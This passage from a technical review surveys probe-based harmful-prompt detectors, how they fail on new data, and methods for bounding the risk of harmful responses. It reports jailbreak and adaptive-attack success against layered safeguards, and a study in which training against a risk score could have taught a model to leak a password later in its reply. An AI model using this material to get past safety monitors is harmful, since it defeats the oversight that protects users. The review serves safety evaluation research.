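| ReFuse | Hidden states of a diffusion model | One extra pass over the prompt | One attack still worked 87% of the time on Dream 7B |
| Text embedding | Text of the prompt | One pass through a small encoder | Can't register a change in the chat model |
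| First-token confidence | Probabilities of the first response token | Almost none | Pointed the wrong way for Vicuna without adjustments |

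## Checking the measurement on new prompts

Researchers usually test a detector on held-out prompts from the same datasets they trained it on. Harmful and harmless prompts often come from different sources, so a detector can pass this test by recognizing a prompt's source instead of its harmfulness. Five checks can reveal this problem, and each has a result that should lead a researcher to reject the measurement.

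### Hold out whole datasets

The first check is to train on all the datasets except one, test on that one, and repeat for every dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this check to 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary harmless text. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

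Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so knowing a prompt's dataset is enough to know its label. Another probe could identify the dataset from the prompt's hidden state 89% of the time. The drop also occurred on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, where it was 12.5 percentage points.

Part of the drop in AUROC may come from how Fomin calculated it. Each held-out dataset has its own classifier, and the calculation pools the scores from all the classifiers. Small differences between the classifiers' scales can then put two prompts in the wrong order, even if each classifier alone would have ranked them correctly.

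Results also vary widely between datasets, which the average does not show. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a similar collection. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the ordinary instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of a set of office emails. On one set of prompt injections, recall was 98.9% with Llama and 0% with the smallest Qwen model. A measurement has failed if it does no better than chance on a held-out dataset that resembles its intended use, even if its average is high.

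When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identify datasets, held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps identify harm. Six other standard remedies raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much larger losses in accuracy with less varied training data. They trained classifiers on the last-token states of seven models, using one harmless dataset (Alpaca) and one harmful dataset at a time. Accuracy was above 98% on familiar data. They report losses of 15 to 99 percentage points on new data, but their results table shows losses of 56 to 99 points on harmful prompts and only 4 to 21 points on harmless ones, so the classifiers labeled most new prompts harmless.

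The published figures suggest that a lower threshold would not repair the detector, as it would if all the scores had shifted down together. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the classifier flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of the harmless Dolly prompts. With Llama 3.1 70B, for example, one classifier flagged 0.5% of HarmBench and 5.4% of Dolly. That classifier may have learned to detect questions, since its harmful training set, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of them. Dolly also contains many questions, whereas HarmBench, like Alpaca, mostly contains instructions.

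### Match the form of harmful and harmless prompts

The next check pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same grammar and length. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write these "cleaned" prompts by replacing the harmful words, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts in a different form, keeping their meaning. The table shows the share that the classifiers still flagged as harmful.

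| Model and source of the prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench | 63.5% | 0% |

All of these prompts are harmless, so every flag is a false alarm. The classifiers had almost perfect accuracy on the original prompts, so for Llama and AdvBench, removing the harm lowered the share flagged by only about 20 percentage points. Changing the form lowered it by another 75. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

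The evidence is strong for these classifiers but weaker for hidden states in general. The percentages suggest that the researchers cleaned whole datasets, so the test probably included near-copies of harmful training prompts with the opposite label. They also did not retrain a classifier with cleaned prompts among its harmless examples. If such a classifier passed the test, the problem would be the training data, not the hidden states.

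When asked whether each prompt was safe, three of the models themselves labeled at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifiers fail to use information the models contain. However, they didn't ask the models about the cleaned prompts, which were the hardest test.

The share of prompts above a threshold is also a crude result for matched pairs. A harmful prompt might score 0.99 and its harmless twin 0.80, so both would exceed a threshold of 0.5 even though the harmful one scored higher. The share of pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher is a better result to report. If that share is close to 50%, the measurement doesn't track harm.

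### Compare with a classifier that sees only text

If word counts predict the label as well as hidden states do, the hidden states may add nothing. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates a label's probability from how often words and short phrases occur with it. Its accuracy on familiar data was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier based on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak datasets.

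*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a rule. A probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the best simple baseline:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{probe}} - \max(A_{\text{majority}},\, A_{\text{text}}),$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy and the majority baseline always gives the more common label. If 70% of prompts are harmless, a text classifier scores 93% and the probe scores 96%, the gain is 3 points. With only 100 test prompts, that is about the size of the random error.

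The text classifier should be strong. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried text classifiers based on single words, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone, and used the best as the baseline. It trained the probes and the text classifiers on 450 XSTest prompts and tested them on 2,474 prompts from other datasets.

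Testing on other datasets is essential because a probe and a word counter can have the same accuracy on familiar data for different reasons. Equal accuracy there doesn't prove that the probe relies on words, and the two can perform differently on new or misleading data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than a probe on its evaluation datasets. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which abilities a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text classifiers. Neither result concerns harmfulness, but both show that a probe can outperform a text classifier on such data.

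A probe with no gain on new data may still be a usable detector. The researcher only needs to drop the claim that it measures something inside the model beyond what the text already shows.

### Compare two harmless collections

A harmfulness score should not separate two collections of harmless prompts. To test this, the researcher treats one collection as the positive class and calculates the AUROC. The ideal result is 0.5, and values far below 0.5 are as bad as values far above it.

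In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran this test on two linear probes in Vicuna 7B, one in an early layer and one in a middle layer. They set each probe's threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions. To test for harm, they used JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on related subjects.

| Measure | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
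|---|---|---|
| AUROC for harmful against harmless prompts | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| AUROC for two harmless collections | 0.866 | 0.792 |
| Plain harmful prompts flagged | 21% | 89% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts flagged | 7% | 26% |

The early-layer probe separates the harmless collections from each other better than it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It therefore largely detects topic, which is enough reason to reject it. The middle-layer probe detects harm well on plain prompts, but its score of 0.792 for separating the harmless collections is also far from 0.5, so its output still depends heavily on where a prompt comes from. This may be one reason why a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 26% of those in JailbreakBench.

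If one collection contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, even a good harm detector may give them somewhat higher scores. The result is easier to interpret with two ordinary collections, such as recipes and office emails.

### Vary length, language and template

The last check changes something irrelevant about each prompt and measures how far its score moves. If $T(x)$ is the changed version of prompt $x$, a simple summary is

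$$q = \frac{\text{average of } |s(T(x)) - s(x)|}{\bar s_{\text{harmful}} - \bar s_{\text{harmless}}},$$

where $s$ is the projection and the bars are averages over the two sets. In the earlier two-number example, harmful and harmless prompts had average projections of 3.54 and 0.71. If adding a neutral paragraph moves projections by 0.7 on average, $q$ is 0.7 / 2.83, or 25%. A value near 1 means that the irrelevant change matters as much as the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the measurement should not survive that.

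AUROC alone can miss that a threshold no longer works on new prompts. Suppose every harmless prompt scores 0.1, every harmful one scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. If a new template adds 0.5 to every score, AUROC is still 1, but the detector flags every prompt.

To test the effect of length, the researcher can add neutral text before, after or around the request. Adding 200 harmless tokens was enough to lower HERALD's accuracy, and deployed monitors process far longer contexts. To test the effect of templates, the researcher should put harmless requests into the same kind of jailbreak wording that made Doda's probes miss harmful ones.

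The best choice of token can also depend on the dataset. Fomin found that using the last token of the whole prompt instead of the last token of the user's message raised recall from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a set of emails containing prompt injections.

The researcher should test the measurement separately in other languages because most of this evidence, including all of Wang and colleagues' experiments, comes from English. Both the harmful and the harmless prompts should be translated, so that language doesn't become another clue to whether a prompt is harmful. Directions fitted to Yoruba prompts were unreliable even when only the topics changed, so a direction that works in English may have no stable equivalent in another language.

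### Asking the model to classify the prompt

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) try to make probes generalize better by changing the prompt instead of the probe. After the user's message, they add a short instruction asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. They measure the hidden state at the end of the instruction, then discard the instruction so that it doesn't affect the response.

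They tested this on 13 datasets, holding out each in turn. Nine contain malicious prompts (harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompt injections). The table gives averages of the published results for those nine.

| Model | AUROC without the instruction | AUROC with it | Recall at 1% false positives without it | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 18% | 42% |
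| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30% | 35% |

For Llama, the instruction reduces the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order on new datasets from about 10% to 6%, a drop of more than a third. It does little for Qwen, which started from a higher score. At the strict threshold, the probes still miss about half or more of the malicious prompts. These figures may be optimistic because they depend on the operator knowing which threshold gives 1% false positives on new data, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found that such thresholds don't transfer well.

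An instruction to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well on AUROC as one that named the real classes. David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify, rather than giving it the criterion, improves the ranking. Naming the real classes mattered more at the strict threshold, where the A/B version lowered Llama's recall by 8 points.

The A/B result shows only that the gain doesn't come from words in the instruction, which are the same for every prompt. David and Fomin also argue that it rules out trigger words, but Wang and colleagues were concerned with trigger words in the user's prompt, and David and Fomin did not test cleaned twins. They don't claim that their probe measures true harmfulness. Their reply shows that detectors can generalize better than before, but it doesn't establish what the detectors detect.

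Any added text can change the results. On Llama, adding an instruction to read the message carefully raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.89 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.83 to 0.63 on another, even though the researchers had retrained the probe for the new instruction. The average AUROC across datasets changed by less than half a point.

David and Fomin also computed difference-of-means directions, each time leaving out one source of malicious prompts and testing on it. Without any added text, the AUROC was 0.93 for Llama and 0.96 for Qwen, so a single direction generalized well to new kinds of attack. For Gemma it was 0.74, and directions from different sources were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding an instruction raised the AUROC to about 0.93. However, the model does not produce its response from the state after the instruction, so this method is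 better suited to detecting malicious prompts than to measuring the shift a prompt causes.

### Where hidden states beat text

Whether hidden states or text work better depends on the kind of attack. Fomin compared held-out probes with Llama Guard at similar false-positive rates (3.7% and 3.0%). Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests, while the probes caught 64.7%. The probes caught more jailbreaks (59.5% against 28.9%) and more instructions hidden in outside documents (53.1% against 27.4%). Llama Guard was not designed to detect hidden instructions, so the last comparison is weak evidence about text classifiers in general.

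In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) made a closer comparison by training four kinds of probe and a text classifier on the same data. They also tested the released version of Qwen3Guard, another text classifier. The main task was to judge Qwen2.5 32B's responses to two kinds of jailbreak, given both the prompt and the response.

| Test | Best probe | Best text classifier |
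|---|---|---|
| AUROC on complete responses | 0.982 | 0.996 |
| Harmful responses caught while the model writes | 91.3% | 94.8% |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged while the model writes | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| AUROC on responses from a Qwen3 4B reasoning model | 0.887 | 0.955 |
| Extra arithmetic operations per conversation | 4.5 million | 3.4 trillion |

Classifiers that read text are more accurate, but probes that read hidden states need less compute. As with SIREN, that advantage disappears when the probe has to judge another model's responses, which Guan and colleagues ran through Qwen2.5 32B. The most accurate probe also had a less stable threshold. When set to give 5% false positives, it gave 19.0%, compared with 5.6% for Qwen3Guard, although the researchers had only 51 safe responses for calibration.

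Most of these results concern detection after the response has begun, when the text itself contains evidence of harm. A smaller experiment tested whether harm could be predicted before the final answer, using 1,250 responses from the reasoning model. Text classifiers given only the prompt did no better than guessing. Probes on the model's written reasoning reached an AUROC of up to 0.70, and text classifiers given the same reasoning reached 0.67. The text classifiers did better than the probes at distinguishing safe from harmful responses to the same prompt, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.80 against 0.61 for the best probe.

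This is not strong evidence against prediction from the prompt, because the text classifiers had learned to judge prompts together with responses, and Guan and colleagues did not test a probe on the prompt alone.

They also compared editing a model's hidden states with fine-tuning as ways to make it safer. With only 200 carefully chosen pairs of safe and unsafe responses, the best editing method left a small Qwen model with an attack success rate of 27%, compared with 34% for fine-tuning. With 5,406 pairs, fine-tuning lowered the rate to 0.3%, while editing left it at 26%.

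### Prompts adapted to the detector

A detector that performs well on ordinary harmful prompts can still fail on prompts adapted to evade it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, neither probe flagged any of 300 such prompts. None of the five checks covers this risk, and Guan and colleagues did not test it.

The test should also include the model without a detector, because a detector can have a high detection rate against an attack that rarely works and so add little protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe flagged 48 of 100 attack prompts, but without any detector the model had given a harmful response to only one of those 48.

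Testing with one kind of attack is not enough. A separate guard model lowered attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 3% under one attack, but a different attack with about a thirtieth of the search effort succeeded 19% of the time. Adding more detectors helped less than their individual results suggested. Based on tests of six safeguards one at a time, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have expected attacks on the combination to succeed 47% of the time, but they measured 57%. With the guard model added, attacks succeeded only 2% of the time, but the system refused 83% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts.

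## Bounding the risk from a given prompt or set of prompts

A detector can rank prompts by risk without showing how often the model will give a harmful response. That takes an estimate of $r(x)$, the probability of a harmful response to prompt $x$, or a bound on it. An estimate can be too high or too low. A lower bound can prove that a model is not safe enough, but showing that it is safe enough requires an upper bound.

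### What sampling can rule out

The simplest approach is to sample independent responses and judge each one. If the risk is $r$, the chance that $n$ responses are all harmless is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 1,000 responses are all harmless, the bound is about 0.3%, or about 3,000 harmful responses in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million responses, all harmless.

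When some responses are harmful, the Clopper–Pearson method gives exact bounds on the risk. For $k$ harmful responses, the upper bound is the risk at which $k$ or fewer would occur 5% of the time, and the lower bound is the risk at which $k$ or more would occur 5% of the time.

| Harmful responses in 1,000 | Estimate | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.30% | 0.08% | 0.77% |

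A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper bound in the first row to 0.37%.

With many prompts, a few of the separate bounds may be wrong. For the bounds on 100 prompts all to hold with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence of 99.95%. After 1,000 harmless responses to each prompt, the bound is then 0.76%. Evaluators can also draw 1,000 prompts at random from ordinary traffic and sample one response to each. If all the responses are harmless, the 0.3% bound applies to the average risk across that traffic. A model could meet this bound and still respond harmfully every time to 0.25% of the prompts in that traffic.

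All these bounds concern what the judge labels harmful. If a judge catches only 80% of harmful responses, 1,000 responses without a flag give an upper bound of 0.3% / 0.8, or about 0.37%. False alarms cause more trouble. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that allows for both kinds of error. They use a small set of human-labeled responses to estimate $s$ and $f$, the shares of harmful and harmless responses that the judge flags. To certify with 95% confidence that the risk is below a limit $\alpha$, the judge must then flag less than a share $c$ of a larger set:

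$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n} + \frac{\alpha^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}},$$

where $\alpha' = f + (s-f)\alpha$ is the share of flags expected at the limit, $n$ is the size of the larger set, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the human-labeled set.

Suppose $s$ is estimated at 0.9 from 50 harmful responses and $f$ at 0.05 from 450 harmless ones, and the judge then labels another 10,000 responses. For a limit of 5%, the expected share of flags is 9.25% and the threshold is 7.5%. Most of the gap between them comes from uncertainty about $f$. For a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.4%, but this judge flags about 5% of a perfectly safe model's responses, so even that model would nearly always fail. Certifying a very low risk therefore requires a judge with almost no false alarms, or people to check the flagged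 responses.

The formula can also understate uncertainty. If the judge happened to catch all five harmful responses in a small human-labeled set, $s$ would be 1 with zero estimated uncertainty, even though the judge might miss other harmful responses.

### Making rare responses common

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much risk checking only one response can miss. They gave five chat models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful response.

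| Model | One response at temperature 0 | 10,000 responses at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors also add up over 10,000 responses per request. A judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of the requests, even if the model were safe. The 17.9% for OLMo suggests the judge's error rate on OLMo's responses is much lower than one in 10,000, but it may be higher for other models.

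Sampling 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered model that gives harmful responses more often, then correct for the alteration. If $p$ is the original model's probability for a response and $q$ is the altered model's, the estimate from $M$ responses is

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,O(x, y_i),$$

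where the judge's label $O$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful response with probability 0.1% and the altered model gives it with probability 50%. Each time it appears, it counts as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If it appears 48 times in 100 samples, the estimate is 48 × 0.002 / 100, or 0.096%. In 100 samples from the original model, the response would not appear at all 90% of the time.

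Angell and colleagues alter the model by steering its hidden states away from refusal, using the refusal direction from Arditi and colleagues. They can also blend the altered model's next-token probabilities with the original ones, or switch back to the original model after a few tokens. After the switch, $p$ and $q$ are equal for each new token, so the rest of the response doesn't affect the correction. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by testing combinations on 10% of the requests.

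With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, and it reduced the number of samples by the most when the behavior was rare.

These estimates are correct on average, but they are not bounds, because a single estimate can be far too low if the altered model rarely gives a kind of harmful response that the original model does give. Suppose the original model gives such a response 1% of the time and the altered model 0.01% of the time. The response would be missing from 95% of 500-sample sets drawn from the altered model, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. The main comparison left out requests that had no harmful response in 10,000 ordinary samples, so the smallest published estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are unchecked.

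Angell and colleagues also had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk was 0.00001% in the original wording and 28% in the riskiest rewording. A bound on the risk from one prompt is therefore very weak evidence of the risk from the same request in other words.

### A lower bound that cannot be too high

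*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also uses a direction in the hidden states to look for harmful responses to one fixed prompt. But it uses the direction only to decide where to search and doesn't change the model's probabilities, so there is no bias to correct.

They treat all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token, and multiply the token probabilities along a branch to get its probability. The search has five steps:

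1. An unrestricted model writes 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt. The difference between their mean hidden states gives the direction.
2. Each unfinished response gets a score that rises with its probability and with the similarity between its hidden states and the direction.
3. The algorithm extends the response with the highest score by each of its 10 or 20 most probable next tokens.
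4. If the judge labels an extended response harmful, the algorithm adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it. Otherwise, the response stays in the search.
5. After half of the computing budget, the algorithm extends the most promising responses with only their most probable next token.

The running total is the lower bound:

$$\sum_{y \,\in\, \text{harmful branches found}} P(y \mid x) \;\le\; r(x).$$

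For example, suppose the search finds one harmful branch with probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001 and a separate one with probability 0.98 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. The risk is then at least their sum, 0.12%. This lower bound is certain, not just 95% confident, and a bad direction can loosen it but can't invalidate it. The search gives no upper bound because the unexplored branches could contain any amount of further harm.

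Nazeri and colleagues compared the search with ordinary sampling, giving each about 1,000 generated tokens. They asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. At temperature 1, no sampled response was harmful, so the 95% interval for the risk was 0% to 5.2%. The search established that the risk was at least 4 in 10 million. For a similar question to Phi-4, the proven lower bound was only about 2 in 100 trillion.

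The softmax gives every token some probability, so any response is possible unless the sampling settings exclude it. A lower bound is therefore informative only if it is well above zero, and the search's bound can be extremely weak. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for ways to rob a bank, 8.6% of sampled responses were harmful in one setting, which gives a lower bound of 2.4%. The search gave a lower bound of 4 in a billion, about 6 million times smaller. The search is therefore most useful when sampling finds no harmful responses. It is also useful because it supplies examples of them.

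The bound also depends on the judge, which in most of the experiments was a list of words. For the bank robbery question, the list included "fire", "gun" and "tunnel", so a refusal that mentioned guns would count as harmful. One of the three words for the explosive named the acid in vinegar. The calculation assumes that once a response is harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. This is always true with a word list, but a judge that reads the whole response might label a dangerous opening harmless if a correction follows, and the bound would then no longer be certain.

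### Rare outputs over a distribution of prompts

*BEAVER* (2025) computes deterministic bounds for each prompt in a random sample, then uses statistics to bound the share of risky prompts in the distribution sampled. Its distributions combine each request with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts. For example, if none of 300 sampled prompts were risky, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of risky prompts would be about 1%.

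For much rarer events, sampling finds nothing to count. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem of low-probability estimation for language models. They ran the models at temperature 0, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt. The goal is to estimate

$$P_{x \sim D}\big(M(x) = t\big),$$

the probability that the model $M$ gives the token $t$ after a prompt drawn from the distribution $D$.

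The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of artificial prompts, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal characters. Running 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution through each model gave reference values for the token probabilities. The tokens chosen for the test had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens.

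Importance sampling here changes the prompts rather than the model. One version treats each prompt position separately and samples tokens more often if they tend to raise the logit of $t$. Another takes a random walk toward prompts that favor $t$, changing one token at a time. Both then correct for the change by weighting each prompt by the ratio of its original probability to its new one, as Angell and colleagues do for responses.

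Activation extrapolation instead estimates the probability from hidden states, without finding a prompt that produces $t$. The better version splits each final hidden state into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 real states give 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the model gives $t$ when two numbers add up to at least 10, and three prompts give the pairs (6, 1), (2, 5) and (1, 2). None of these pairs reaches 10, but one of the nine possible combinations does (6 with 5), so the estimate is one in nine. This works if the two parts vary independently, but the estimate is too high if a high first number never occurs with a high second one.

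Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. The version of importance sampling that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk version did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find a prompt that causes the rare output. In their example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

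In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object to how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Wu and Hilton's score was undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets users set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

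They also introduce an estimator that works on hidden states in stages. Let $g$ be the logit of $t$ minus the highest other logit, so that the model gives $t$ when $g$ reaches 0. With rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \cdots < L_K = 0$ and $L_0 = -\infty$,

$$P(g \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(g \ge L_k \mid g \ge L_{k-1}).$$

The method fits a distribution to real hidden states and samples from it. At each level, it discards the states that fall short, copies the others and moves the copies slightly at random. If 10% of states pass at each of six levels, the probability of passing all six is one in a million.

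The best method depends on how errors are scored. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new estimator was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation was better because its estimates tend to be too high. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A tendency to overestimate is useful for safety, but it does not provide an upper bound, and Parulekar and Liu describe their method as estimation rather than certification. Their artificial hidden states may not correspond to any prompt. The reference values are also noisy, since a probability of one in a billion is estimated from about four occurrences.

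All these tests concern single rare tokens, not whole harmful responses, in models with at most four layers. The prompts are made of independently chosen tokens and are nothing like real requests. The results show which ideas might be worth extending, but they give no evidence yet about the risk from a deployed chat model.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A developer may be able to test only 1,000 prompts before a model receives millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test to the riskiest one in deployment. They first measure $p$, the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They then fit a line to the ten highest scores:

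$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. In terms of probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Three more tenfold steps shrink it to 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt in a million is $10^{-2.5}$, or about 0.3%.

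Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude chat models and their base models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value. Across all settings, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. Most of the tests measured the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword because this takes much less compute than sampling and judging responses.

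The forecast assumes that the test contains the same kinds of prompts as deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split its error into three parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G.$$

$T$ is random noise, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. $C$ depends on how the highest scores curve away from a straight line, and can have either sign. $G$ is the error from a rare, risky kind of prompt that is missing from the test, and always makes the forecast too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

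They propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and use the squared forecast error as the training loss. A model could lower this loss by becoming riskier. In one experiment without protection against this, the highest probability of an unwanted response rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore applies only the parts of each update that would lower a prompt's risk score.

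In the main language-model experiment, Qwen3 0.6B was instructed never to reveal a password. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training directly against leaks and correcting the forecast afterward each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting traps. The new method reduced the error by a factor of 14, which was no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher reward. However, correcting the forecast afterward helped more with the new method.

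Training against a risk score can also make the score misleading. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a 4-billion-parameter version by sampling 8,064 longer responses. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model leaked it in none.

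The results on real prompts are more modest. The first training runs on toxic prompts ruined the model's ordinary replies. Gentler training kept those replies normal and reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2, improving them for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Even an accurate forecast is still an estimate, and it could be far too low if a new kind of attack appears after deployment.

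### An upper bound from a restricted model

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) obtains an upper bound by changing the system that produces the response. Its method, VALID, is meant for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. VALID adds a small guide model that is trained only on text about the chatbot's subject and is never given the user's prompt.

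The main model $L$ writes a response $y$ of $N$ tokens. The system returns it only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$

where $G(y)$ is the guide model's probability for the response and $k$ sets how strict the test is. Otherwise, the main model tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then the system declines to answer. Each attempt produces $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$, and $y$ can pass only if that probability is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. The probability that the whole system $S$ returns $y$ is therefore

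$$S(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\,T\,G(y).$$

The right side doesn't contain the prompt, so the bound holds for every prompt, including any jailbreak. Suppose an off-topic response has 20 tokens and the guide model gives each a probability of 1%, so $G(y) = 10^{-40}$. With $k = 5$ and one attempt, the bound is $2^{100} \times 10^{-40}$, or about one in 8 billion.

In the medical experiment, the main model was Llama 3 8B and the guide model had 184 million parameters. With $k$ set to reject 10% of acceptable responses, 95% of off-topic responses had a bound below one in 10 billion. To get a bound of at most one in 100,000 for every off-topic response in the test set, the system had to reject about 15% of acceptable ones, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. When the bound was tightened to one in 10 billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

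The bound applies to one exact response, not to the whole set of off-topic responses. If a billion wordings of the same forbidden answer each had a probability of one in 10 billion, the chance of getting one of them would be 10%. Adding up the bounds would cover the whole set, but the set is far too large to list. Emde and colleagues suggest that a system with 10 requests per second needs a bound of about one in a billion to limit off-topic responses to roughly one a year, but that calculation only works for a single forbidden response.

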